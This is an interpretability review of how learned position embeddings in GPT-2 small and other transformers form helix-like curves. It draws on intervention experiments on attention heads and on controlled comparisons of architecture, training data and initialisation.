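The rotation in GPT-2 small is real, because the similarity between position vectors rises at regular intervals even without PCA. It is less certain that the curve has a straight axis, as a true helix does. A helix advances along its axis at a constant rate, while the slowest component of a merely smooth curve is half a cosine cycle. The two are hard to distinguish in a plot, because half a cosine cycle is almost straight through the middle and flattens only near the ends. GPT-2's vectors also have nearly constant length, which limits how long a straight axis could be, and the plot omits about a tenth of the variance. A rotating curve that drifts slowly across the surface of a sphere fits these measurements at least as well as a helix.

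The evidence of periodicity is strongest for ALBERT, but the word "helix" fits its curve least well because the curve winds in several planes at once. In BERT, there is evidence of a smooth curve at short range but not of a regular rotation.

The doubt is greatest for curves that make only one turn, such as the character-count curve in Llama-3.1-8B. A random walk looks nearly the same when plotted, with one component that changes steadily and two that form a loop. Its loop combines a wave of one cycle with a wave of one and a half cycles, whereas a helix's loop combines two waves of the same frequency. That difference is easy to miss in a plot of a single turn.

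## Do attention heads depend on the curve?

The first explanation requires attention heads that compute with the position curve. Under the other two, the curve could be a by-product that the trained model makes little use of. Researchers cannot tell from the curve's shape whether attention heads use it, so they have changed the position vectors and observed the effect on attention.

### Blurring the position table

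In a follow-up to *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia divided the position table of GPT-2 small into groups of five consecutive rows and replaced each row with its group's average, so every token in a group had the same position vector. The model's output hardly changed, even with groups of 10 or 20. Performance began to break down at groups of about 50 or 100.

One prompt contained more than ten requests to repeat a string exactly, and the last string was "apple orange". GPT-2 assigned a probability above 99 per cent to "apple" or a variant of it as the first word of the reply. When Yedidia swapped the two words, "orange" got the same probability. Both results held with the blurred table. If both words fell in the same group, a model that got word order only from the table could not have determined which came first.

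Blurring removes fast waves from the table but leaves slow ones almost intact. If a wave repeats every P positions, averaging over n positions multiplies its height by

sin(πn/P) / (n sin(π/P))

The next table gives the share of the height that remains. A period of 256 corresponds to a helix with four turns over GPT-2's 1,024 positions.

| Group size | Period 256 | Period 34 | Period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
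| 5 | 99.9% | 97% | 65% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 86% | 0% |
| 20 | 99% | 52% | 0% |
| 50 | 94% | 22% | 0% |
| 100 | 77% | 2% | 0% |

Groups of ten therefore erase the fast waves that a head would need to pick out the previous token by rotation. GPT-2 does not seem to need these waves, at least on Yedidia's prompts. But the large, slow loops remain, so the test cannot show that the model doesn't use the helix. The model breaks down at groups of 50 to 100, which suggests that it needs a rough position from the table.

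Yedidia also looked at individual heads. In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads are previous-token heads in the loose sense that, on average, they give the previous token more attention than a token at any other distance. The clearest is L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, counting both from 0), which gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as the distance with the next most attention. In L2H2 and L3H3, the factor is only about three. Blurring the table in groups of ten left L4H11's pattern nearly identical and didn't affect L2H2 or L3H3 either.

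### A second helix inside the network

These heads must get the order of neighbouring tokens from somewhere else. Yedidia's answer is the causal mask, combined with early heads that spread their attention over all previous tokens. A simple case shows how this can work. If a head attends equally to every token up to position t, the positional part of its output is the running average of the position vectors:

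m(t) = (p(0) + … + p(t)) / (t + 1)

One token later, the average has moved by

m(t + 1) − m(t) = (p(t + 1) − m(t)) / (t + 2)

In a blurred table, p stays the same for ten positions in a row, but m still moves a little towards it at each step, so the output restores the order of the ten tokens. The steps get smaller as the text gets longer, and at position 500 each one covers about a five-hundredth of the remaining gap.

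To see the positional signal that GPT-2 builds, Yedidia gave the model a single word repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average vector at each layer. Without position vectors, every head would average identical vectors and the residual stream would be the same at every position, so the remaining differences must come from the position table, either directly or through attention. These differences were almost the same whichever word Yedidia used.

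At layer 2, these vectors also form a helix. It lies in almost the same three dimensions as the original, with angles of 8 to 10 degrees between the two spaces, but follows a different path. Song and Zhong likewise found that GPT-2's early layers add their own positional signal, although they averaged over many texts instead of repeating a word.

Yedidia then blurred this second helix in groups of ten. Blurring it just before layer 2 badly damaged the attention pattern of L2H2, but blurring it just before layer 4 made little difference to L4H11. This is the most direct evidence that some of GPT-2's heads depend on a position curve, though not on the one in the embedding table. The damage shows that L2H2 needs fine differences between neighbouring positions, but not that those positions have to lie on a helix, because blurring would remove the same differences from any curve.

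### Rising scores and a dip at the current token

L2H2 uses the curve differently from how the first explanation describes. In the derivation of a previous-token head, the query points at the previous token's place on the curve. According to Yedidia, L2H2's query points along the curve toward later positions, so near the current token, later tokens get higher scores. The mask removes all tokens after the current one, and the head lowers the score of any token that matches the current token, including the current token itself. This leaves the previous token with the highest score.

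On a circle of radius r, a query of length r that points along the direction of travel at position i gives the token at position j the score

r² sin ω(j − i) = r² cos(ω(j − i) − 90°)

The right-hand side is the score of a rotating head whose target lies a quarter of a turn ahead, where the mask hides it. The same kind of matrix can therefore do both jobs, but at the new angle the scores of neighbours differ by about r²ω, compared with r²ω²/2 next to a peak. For a helix with four turns, the new difference is about 80 times as large, and the gain needed to isolate one token falls from about 6,600 to about 80. Yedidia expects the larger difference to matter because word information leaks into the positional directions and would swamp very small differences.

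A circle alone would fail in a long text, because the sine reaches its maximum again three-quarters of a turn back. With four turns over the context window, a token 192 positions back would get the highest score. Something else must lower the scores of distant tokens, perhaps a term that rises steadily with position, like the one Kamoda and colleagues found in the first layer. But such a term can also produce the local slope without any rotation, and a straight line would be enough to supply it. Yedidia's account of L2H2 therefore supports a weaker claim than the first explanation makes. The head needs a curve that keeps advancing, but it may not need the curve to turn.

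Yedidia observed a side effect of the dip at the current token. When the previous token is the same word as the current one, its score also falls, so the pattern breaks down at repeated words.

L4H11 has no such dip. Its scores before the softmax peak distinctly at the previous token, and Yedidia believes that it combines the outputs of at least six less precise heads in layers 1 to 3. As evidence, Yedidia left the position table intact but stopped every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, which disrupted L4H11's pattern. The intervention also disables the earlier previous-token heads at those tokens, so it confirms that L4H11 relies on earlier layers but doesn't identify what it gets from them.

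L4H11 helps GPT-2 copy text. When the string to repeat was "ninja turtle pirate" and the reply had reached "ninja", GPT-2 gave "turtle" a probability of 99 per cent. Yedidia redirected L4H11's attention so that "pirate" would appear to follow "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The probability of "pirate" rose to 65 per cent and that of "turtle" fell to 26 per cent. Redirecting the attention without doubling the output had little effect, probably because other heads supply the same information.

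Yedidia judged most of these effects by eye, from a few attention plots in one model. The only commenter on the post asked for the same plots for every head in the first two layers. Heads in the first layer read the position table directly, so blurring should affect them most.

Later work supports the general picture but does not repeat the interventions. *positional kernels of attention heads* estimates each head's positional preference from its average keys over about 500 web texts. In GPT-2 small, the second layer has many heads that attend broadly and depend little on the words, and it comes just before the layers with many local heads. Yedidia's account requires this order, with broad averages before precise heads.

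Farrell's two-layer model works differently because its previous-token head can get token order only from the position table. The head has to be in the first layer, since the induction heads in the second layer depend on it. GPT-2 small has more layers in which to compute token order, so a helix in both models does not imply that they use the same mechanism.

### Do the heads' weights match the curve?

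Song and Zhong examined the trained weights. They split the query-key score into four parts, as in the first-layer expansion, but replaced the rows of the position table with the positional means, so the split works at any layer. One part compares the positional means of the two tokens, and the other three involve the words and their context.

Song and Zhong found that the weights of many heads line up with the roughly 20 directions in which the positional means vary most. If a head's combined Q and K matrix favoured no particular directions, only (20/768)², or about 0.07 per cent, of its squared weight would be in the part that compares these directions with one another, so the alignment is unlikely to be an accident. They also found that in more than 43 per cent of GPT-2's heads (at least 62 of the 144 in GPT-2 small), the purely positional part of the score is highest at the current token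 for over 80 per cent of positions.

This second result has several possible causes. One is a rotation by an angle of zero, which the first explanation would predict for a head that attends more to nearby tokens. A head that matches similar vectors would also produce this result, because when position vectors are about equally long, each has its largest inner product with itself. Such a head might match repeated words and respond to position as a side effect. A score that rises steadily with position also peaks at the current token among the tokens the mask leaves visible. L2H2 is an example of this last case if Yedidia is right that its dip comes from matching words and not from position.

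Alignment shows which directions a head is sensitive to, but not whether its behaviour depends on them. The three parts of the score that involve words may outweigh the positional part, as in the first-layer head whose real attention did not follow Kamoda and colleagues' prediction from position alone. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar difficulty: natural language contains no purely positional data, so researchers know little about how position and meaning interact in the score. A causal test would be to remove the 20 directions from one head at a time and measure the change in its attention.

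### Moving a sentence along the position table

Another test keeps the words and their order but assigns them later rows of the position table. For example, a sentence at positions 1 to 10 might move to positions 101 to 110. On a perfect helix, the distances between its position vectors stay the same, so heads that use relative position should behave as before. A loss in performance then measures how far the model departs from this ideal behavior.

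What the loss measures depends on how the heads use the helix. Suppose the sentence moves by s positions. A score that compares two points on the circle, such as r² cos ω(i − j − k), does not change. A score that rises in proportion to j grows by the same amount for every token, and the softmax cancels the increase. But a head can also compare the circle with a query that does not rotate, which gives a score such as

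b cos(ωj − β)

and this becomes b cos(ωj + ωs − β). The preferred positions then change relative to the sentence, even though the helix is perfect. The test therefore checks the curve and the heads' use of it together.

Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, ran this test on eleven models with learned position tables. One measure was BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of English sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model gets the pair right if it assigns that sentence the lower perplexity. All the models except RoBERTa did much worse on shifted sentences. In GPT-2, more than 70 per cent of the sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift. If the starting position made no difference, the lowest perplexities would be spread over all the shifts.

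Sinha and colleagues also measured how far back each head attends on average, using 5,000 BLiMP sentences and position shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300. In GPT-2 small and medium, the distances changed drastically in every layer. They changed less in BART, which uses a causal mask in its decoder but not its encoder, and were much more stable in RoBERTa.

These results show that GPT-2 does not use only relative position, but they do not measure the quality of its helix very well. A short sentence with no shift lies entirely within the first 100 positions, where Gibson found the lengths of GPT-2's vectors least regular. Comparing a shift of 100 with one of 200 would avoid this region and test the rest of the curve more fairly.

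The causal mask creates a further problem. In ordinary text, a token at position 300 has 300 tokens before it. In a shifted sentence it may have only five, so the signal that GPT-2 builds from earlier tokens no longer matches the position table. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this kind of mismatch is why models with a causal mask are affected most. The mismatch cannot explain the changes in the first layer, whose heads compute their scores before any such signal exists. But the researchers also kept a marker at the start of the text in its original place, because moving it made the results worse. Each shift therefore moved the sentence further from the marker, which would have changed the scores even in a head that responded only to distance.

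RoBERTa tolerated shifts best even though its position vectors have no periodic similarity, while GPT-2, which has a clear helix, tolerated them badly. RoBERTa's result fits Yamamoto and Matsuzaki's finding that heads in the model attend by relative position using waves of many frequencies. A visible helix is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses relative position. OPT-350M, whose vectors are periodic like GPT-2's, tolerated shifts better than the GPT-2 model of similar size, so periodicity does not determine how well a model tolerates shifts.

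Sinha and colleagues also tested OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters on six language tasks. With five worked examples in the prompt, shifting the text reduced performance by 2 to 40 per cent on most tasks, and without examples the losses were larger. Bigger models were more sensitive, but the effect was erratic. On one paraphrase task without examples, the 30-billion-parameter model did best when the text was shifted by 300 positions. These losses show how strongly a position table can tie a model to absolute positions, but they do not test the role of a helix, since most OPT models have no periodic similarity.

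Additional training did not remove the dependence. The researchers fine-tuned models on three small tasks with the text at one starting position, and accuracy fell whenever they tested at a different one. Models trained and tested at the same nonzero shift also did worse than models with no shift, so the mismatch cannot be the whole cause. Earlier researchers trained a translation model with randomly shifted positions from the beginning, and it handled sentence lengths outside its training data better. A position table can thus support relative position when training rewards it directly, which GPT-2's ordinary training apparently does only in part.

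### Curves that other parts of the model use

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the curve for character counts changes where the model breaks lines, and some attention heads rotate one curve to compare it with another. Even where a curve exists, how much heads use its geometry depends on the model. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* tested four other ordered quantities, including bracket depth and indentation, in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. Simple curves appeared when the model could determine the quantity from individual tokens, but not when it had to combine information from several positions. The twisting of these curves was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models.

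The neurons that follow attention could also use GPT-2's position curve. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* describes how such neurons can calculate the distance between two tokens, using a pair of neurons for each reference point on the curve. Both neurons receive the same signal that the tokens are near that point, but they receive the difference between the tokens' position vectors with opposite signs. Subtracting one neuron's output from the other's cancels the shared signal, along with any noise in it, and leaves a number proportional to the distance.

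This makes the mechanism less sensitive to interference from words, although noise can still cause errors at the switch from one reference point to the next. With this mechanism, GPT-2 would have a use for a smooth position curve even if no head rotated it. Blurring the position vectors just before these neurons would directly test the mechanism, because two copies of a word in the same group of ten would then seem to be zero tokens apart.

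## Architecture or data: what the controlled comparisons show

GPT-2's design allows its position vectors to take any arrangement, and training on web text arranged them in a curve. Experiments can separate the effects of architecture and data by training the same network on different data or different networks on the same data. Here "architecture" means the layers, the causal mask and the method of encoding position, while "data" means the text and the order of its tokens. Random starting values, the amount of training and other choices belong to neither category but can also affect the curve. Few existing comparisons change only one of these factors, so each result depends on what else differed.

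### The same design with different data

Song and Zhong trained a small GPT-2-style model on addition problems written as text, such as 48213+90577=138790, using numbers of 5 to 10 digits. The longest string had 33 characters. The model had four layers with four heads each and solved over 99 per cent of new problems of these lengths. The Gram matrix of its positional means broke up into patches with sharp edges, whereas GPT-2's is smooth. The ten lowest frequencies in each direction accounted for about 50 per cent of the matrix's energy, compared with more than 99 per cent in GPT-2.

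The contrast is greater than it appears from these figures. A table for 33 positions has only 33 frequencies in each direction, so the ten lowest would hold about 30 per cent of the energy even if all the positional means were perpendicular to one another, with no smoothness. For GPT-2's table, which covered 512 positions, the corresponding figure is 2 per cent.

GPT-2 small is also much larger than the addition model, so size could explain part of the difference. Song and Zhong's Shakespeare model, NanoGPT, is a closer match to the addition model because it is small and works character by character. Its ten lowest frequencies held 84 per cent of the energy, compared with about 8 per cent for perpendicular vectors over its 128 positions. A small character-level model can therefore learn smooth positional structure from language. NanoGPT still differs from the addition model in width, context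 length and training settings.

Neighbouring characters matter less in addition problems than they usually do. Each digit of an L-digit answer depends most directly on a digit of the second number L + 1 characters earlier (6 to 12 characters). The mix of characters also changes abruptly with position. The first five are always digits, but any of the next six may be the plus sign. Cirrincione's case for the sinusoidal encoding assumes that these statistics change smoothly, so it does not apply here.

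The abrupt changes also complicate the measurement. A positional mean includes the average token vector at that position, so when the mix of characters changes abruptly, the mean does too. Some of the sharp edges may come from the characters rather than the position vectors. Plotting the rows of the position table would separate the two effects.

Song and Zhong repeated the experiment with rotary encoding in place of the learned position table, and the positional means again had breaks. The learned table is therefore not the cause of the breaks. On numbers with one to four digits, accuracy was only 8 to 33 per cent with the learned table and 13 to 39 per cent with rotary encoding. Song and Zhong suspect that the lack of smoothness limits what transformers can learn about arithmetic. A simpler explanation for the low accuracy is that neither model had seen numbers that short during training.

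CodeParrot is a pair of models with GPT-2's design, trained on Python code. Luo and Love found periodic similarity between the position vectors of the smaller model (110 million parameters), but the pattern differed from that of GPT-2 small (124 million). The larger CodeParrot (1.5 billion) differed from both the smaller one and the GPT-2 model of the same size.

Models of the same size differ when trained on different text, and the two CodeParrot models differ from each other, so neither design nor data alone determines the pattern. Luo and Love conclude that training data shape it, but the models may also have differed in training length. Without repeated runs from different random seeds, nobody knows how much the pattern varies by chance.

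### The same articles in three orders

Luo and Love's three neuroscience models give a tighter comparison. They shared GPT-2 small's design and were trained on the same kind of articles, but one received the text forwards, one backwards and one in a permuted order. All three developed the same weak decline and single dip in similarity, which an untrained position embedding table lacks.

Reversing a text leaves the distances between its words unchanged, so any explanation based on distance predicts similar results for the first two models. The permuted text is more informative. If the permutation moved individual tokens, neighbouring positions no longer held neighbouring words, so the distance between two words no longer had its usual relation to how well one predicts the other. In that case, the third explanation cannot account for the decline in similarity, at least not through the distances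 between words in ordinary prose.

The causal mask could also explain why a gentle decline in similarity survives permutation. Even in shuffled text, a token at position 300 has almost as many earlier tokens to draw on as one at position 310. How well a model can predict the next word from shuffled text depends partly on how many tokens it has seen, so neighbouring positions present similar tasks, which could make their vectors similar. Nobody has tested this explanation.

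The same models also show that GPT-2 small's design does not force its position vectors to oscillate repeatedly. When trained on neuroscience articles, a model with this design produced one shallow dip instead of GPT-2's regular rises and falls. The difference could come from the data or from the amount of training, because a position table that has moved only a little from its random starting values would also have weak similarities.

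OpenAI's and Stanford's GPT-2 models share a design and learned from similar kinds of web text, but the Stanford curves in Yedidia's plots have more turns. All five Stanford models differ from OpenAI's in this way, so an accident in a single run is unlikely to be the cause. The cause might be small differences between the two text collections, the starting values, the number of training steps or the way the developers cut the text into blocks. Most of the models learned a helix despite these differences, though the number of turns changed.

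### Models without position encoding

The most drastic design change is to remove the position encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained language models on the same text with four position methods, including none. They trained some models to predict the next token, which uses a causal mask, and others to fill in hidden words, which does not. The table gives the models' perplexity on held-out text from the Pile, a large public collection. Figures are comparable only within a column.

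| Position method | Next token, with causal mask | Hidden words, no mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned table | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 4.00 |

With a causal mask, the model without a positional encoding did almost as well as the one with a learned table. Without the mask, training failed. The next-token models had 1.3 billion parameters, and results were similar at three smaller sizes.

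Haviv and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict a token's position from its vector in the residual stream. In the model without an encoding, the probe did no better than random guessing on the first layer's vectors, but within four layers the vectors contained substantial information about position. By the middle of the network, the probe did about as well as it did on the model with a learned table. The probe was most accurate near the start of the text. Haviv and colleagues suggest that the mask lets the model estimate how many tokens come before each one.

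The model also used word order. When the researchers shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. None of these tests shows the shape of the positional signal, because a probe can recover position from vectors arranged in many ways.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* that an untrained model with a causal mask and no position encoding already contains some position information, because its heads spread their attention broadly. An average of t unrelated vectors has a variance proportional to 1/t, so the output shrinks as the number of earlier tokens grows. The effect persisted in a fully trained model. But variance is a single number for each vector, so it can put positions in order without placing them on a curve.

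Zuo and colleagues proposed a second signal in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*. Suppose that a head averages all tokens so far and that the token vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. The average over the first i tokens and the average over the first j tokens, with i < j, then have a cosine similarity of

(1/j) / √(1/i · 1/j) = √(i/j)

The closer positions i and j are, the more similar their running averages. Their similarity follows the same formula as for a random walk, because a running average is a sum of random steps divided by the number of steps. A causal mask can therefore produce smooth similarity between neighbours without training or language.

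Zuo and colleagues trained small models without position encoding on addition and three other digit-string tasks. They measured how often a token's vector was more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens. Random vectors would score about 0.5. On average, untrained models scored 0.97 to 0.99 after the first layer and at least 0.98 in the later layers. Training weakened the pattern, especially near the output, where scores fell to between 0.76 and 0.85. A comparison model without a mask had a learned position table, but its similarities looked random both before and after training.

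The high scores for addition do not necessarily contradict Song and Zhong's result, because the two studies measure different things. Zuo and colleagues compared vectors within a single string and recorded only which similarity was higher, so sharp jumps could leave the score unchanged. Song and Zhong averaged over many strings and measured the jumps themselves.

This difference also limits what the mask can explain. In an untrained model, each text's tokens produce a different random walk. Averaging over many texts cancels the random directions and leaves no shared position curve like the one in GPT-2's table. Zuo and colleagues' probe results are consistent with this. On untrained models, a probe that received the vectors themselves did worst, while one that received each vector's similarity to the last vector did well. The mask supplies information about relative order within a text, but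 the network has to learn any fixed set of directions for position.

### How the mask spreads position through the layers

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, came closest to looking for a shared curve in models without position encoding. They made several versions of an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, including one without position encoding, one with rotary encoding and one with ALiBi, and continued training them on 50 billion tokens of text. They then averaged the vectors at each position over 32,000 text samples and ran PCA on the averages.

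After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinct averages, and the rest lay close together. By the seventh layer, the averages had spread evenly over all positions. Dong and colleagues do not describe a helix or a periodic pattern. All versions started from the same trained weights, so some of their positional structure may have come from those weights.

Much of this signal came from the first four tokens. When the researchers removed these tokens' positional averages from attention in the model without a positional encoding, the averages at positions after 256 no longer resembled the originals (cosine similarity −0.18), and perplexity rose from 7.56 to over 1,000. Removing the averages for positions 4 to 256 instead left a similarity of 0.91. In the rotary model, removing the first four tokens' averages left a similarity of 0.85.

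Another version without an encoding changed only the attention pattern, limiting each token to a window of 512 tokens. The number of positions with distinct averages then grew by about 512 with each layer, and all positions beyond that range had practically the same average. In this case the architecture determines which positions the network can tell apart, but not the shape of the curve they form.

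An explicit positional encoding is still useful. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) finds that a model with no encoding has a higher loss than a rotary model throughout training on 16 billion tokens. At the start of training, the gradients that push attention heads towards positional preferences are much weaker without an encoding, particularly in deeper layers.

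### Starting values

A learned position table has no curve before training. *Weierstrass Positional Encoding for Vision Transformers* (2026) plots an untrained table from an image model. The table's principal components form a shapeless cloud, and its similarity matrix looks like noise apart from the main diagonal. Whether training replaces the cloud with an orderly structure can depend on the size of the random initial values.

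Ito, Cocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*, varied the scale of the positional encodings' starting values while keeping the rest of the network fixed. They drew these values from normal distributions with widths from 0.1 to 2.0 and trained 15 models at each width. Their main task was a puzzle similar to Sudoku on a four-by-four grid. The model received the 16 squares as a single sequence, so it had to learn which squares shared a row or column. It had four layers, one attention head and no causal mask.

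The model learned the training puzzles at every setting, but its accuracy on new puzzles fell from 96 per cent at a width of 0.2 to 89 per cent at 1.0 and 38 per cent at 2.0. When the starting values were small, the learned vectors were close to a two-dimensional version of the sinusoidal encoding after the researchers rotated them to match. Accuracy on new puzzles was lower when the match was worse, with a rank correlation of −0.98 across the settings.

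Theory about simpler networks suggests a reason. Large random vectors already keep the positions far apart, so the network can memorise the training examples without reorganising the vectors. Small vectors contribute little until training enlarges them in directions that help with the task.

Ito and colleagues then trained similar models on two other kinds of data. One came from 15 simulated units in three groups, where units influenced their own group most. The other came from brain scans, with each of 360 brain regions as a token. When the position vectors started with small values, they formed three clusters on the simulated data and partly reproduced the known brain networks on the brain scans.

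These experiments are the clearest evidence that a learned table can take its shape from the data, because nearly the same design produced a grid, a set of clusters and a map of brain networks. One would expect such a table to form a curve when the positions matter mainly through their order along a line, as in text.

The results may not carry over to GPT-2 in detail. GPT-2's starting values have a standard deviation of only 0.01, which seems to put it among the models with small starting values. But the effective scale also depends on the size of the token vectors and on normalisation, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Ito and colleagues did not test language, and suggest that standard encodings may suit ordinary next-token prediction best. Nobody has shown that larger starting values would have prevented GPT-2's helix.

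### The table during training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters through training. In the first stage, the model learned which token tends to follow which. The position table became useful only in the second stage, when the model learned common short phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. Runs with other random seeds went through similar stages.

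The order of the stages matters for the first explanation because the table was already useful before the previous-token heads formed, so those heads cannot be the only reason the model uses position. Other heads may have used relative position earlier, since predicting the end of a phrase requires more than the current token. Tracking the number of turns in GPT-2 small's table from the start of training would show whether the helix appears at the same time as heads that attend at fixed distances.

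### Which features come from where

*Give it Space!* compares two versions of NeoBERT that differ only in how they combine position with word information. With this change, the position vectors went from varying rapidly to varying slowly and smoothly.

| What varied | What stayed the same | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare or addition problems | Small GPT-2-style design | Smooth positional means for Shakespeare, broken for addition | Song and Zhong |
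| Learned table or rotary encoding | Addition problems | Broken in both | Song and Zhong |
| Web text or Python code | GPT-2 design, similar small size | Periodic in both, with different patterns | Luo and Love |
| Order of the text | GPT-2 small's design, neuroscience articles | Similar weak decline in all three | Luo and Love |
| OpenAI's or Stanford's training | GPT-2 design, similar web text | Mostly helices, with more turns in Stanford's | Yedidia |
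| Position method, including none | Training text and model size | Position recoverable without an encoding, given a causal mask | Haviv and colleagues |
| Full attention or a 512-token window | Starting model, training text, no encoding | With the window, position spreads 512 tokens per layer | Dong and colleagues |
| Size of the starting values | Small model without a mask, grid puzzles | Grid-like vectors only with small values | Ito and colleagues |
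| Position added to words or kept separate | NeoBERT design | Rapid variation when added, slow waves when separate | *Give it Space!* |

The architecture determines little about a learned position curve. A causal mask makes position information available in the residual stream, starting from the first tokens, even without a positional encoding. A rotary encoding fixes how attention scores change with distance. But nothing in GPT-2's design requires neighbouring rows of the position table to be similar, and the addition model shows that a network can solve its task without smooth positional means.

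The architecture permits a smooth curve and can make one more or less likely. The NeoBERT comparison is the best evidence for this. A causal mask is not necessary for waves, since ALBERT and RoBERTa have them without one. Wang and Chen found periodic similarity in GPT-2 but not in BERT or RoBERTa. This is only weak evidence that the mask causes periodicity, because these models also differ in training objective and data, and most OPT models have a mask but no such pattern.

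The general layout of the positions follows the data if the starting values are small enough. Data arranged in a grid produces a grid, and text, whose tokens are arranged in a line, usually produces something close to a line or curve. The curve's smoothness also seems to depend on the data, but the results from permuted neuroscience articles suggest that language may not explain all of it. Some of the smoothness may come from the mask, which gives each position slightly more context than the one before.

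The cause of the number of turns is still unclear. The number differs between OpenAI's and Stanford's models, and the periodic pattern changes with model size even when the data stay the same. To separate the influences, researchers could train the GPT-2 small architecture several times on ordinary web text and several times on the same text with the tokens in every block reordered by one fixed permutation. If the frequencies varied as much within each group as between the groups, chance would be the better explanation. If they agreed within each group but differed between groups, the cause would be word order in the text.
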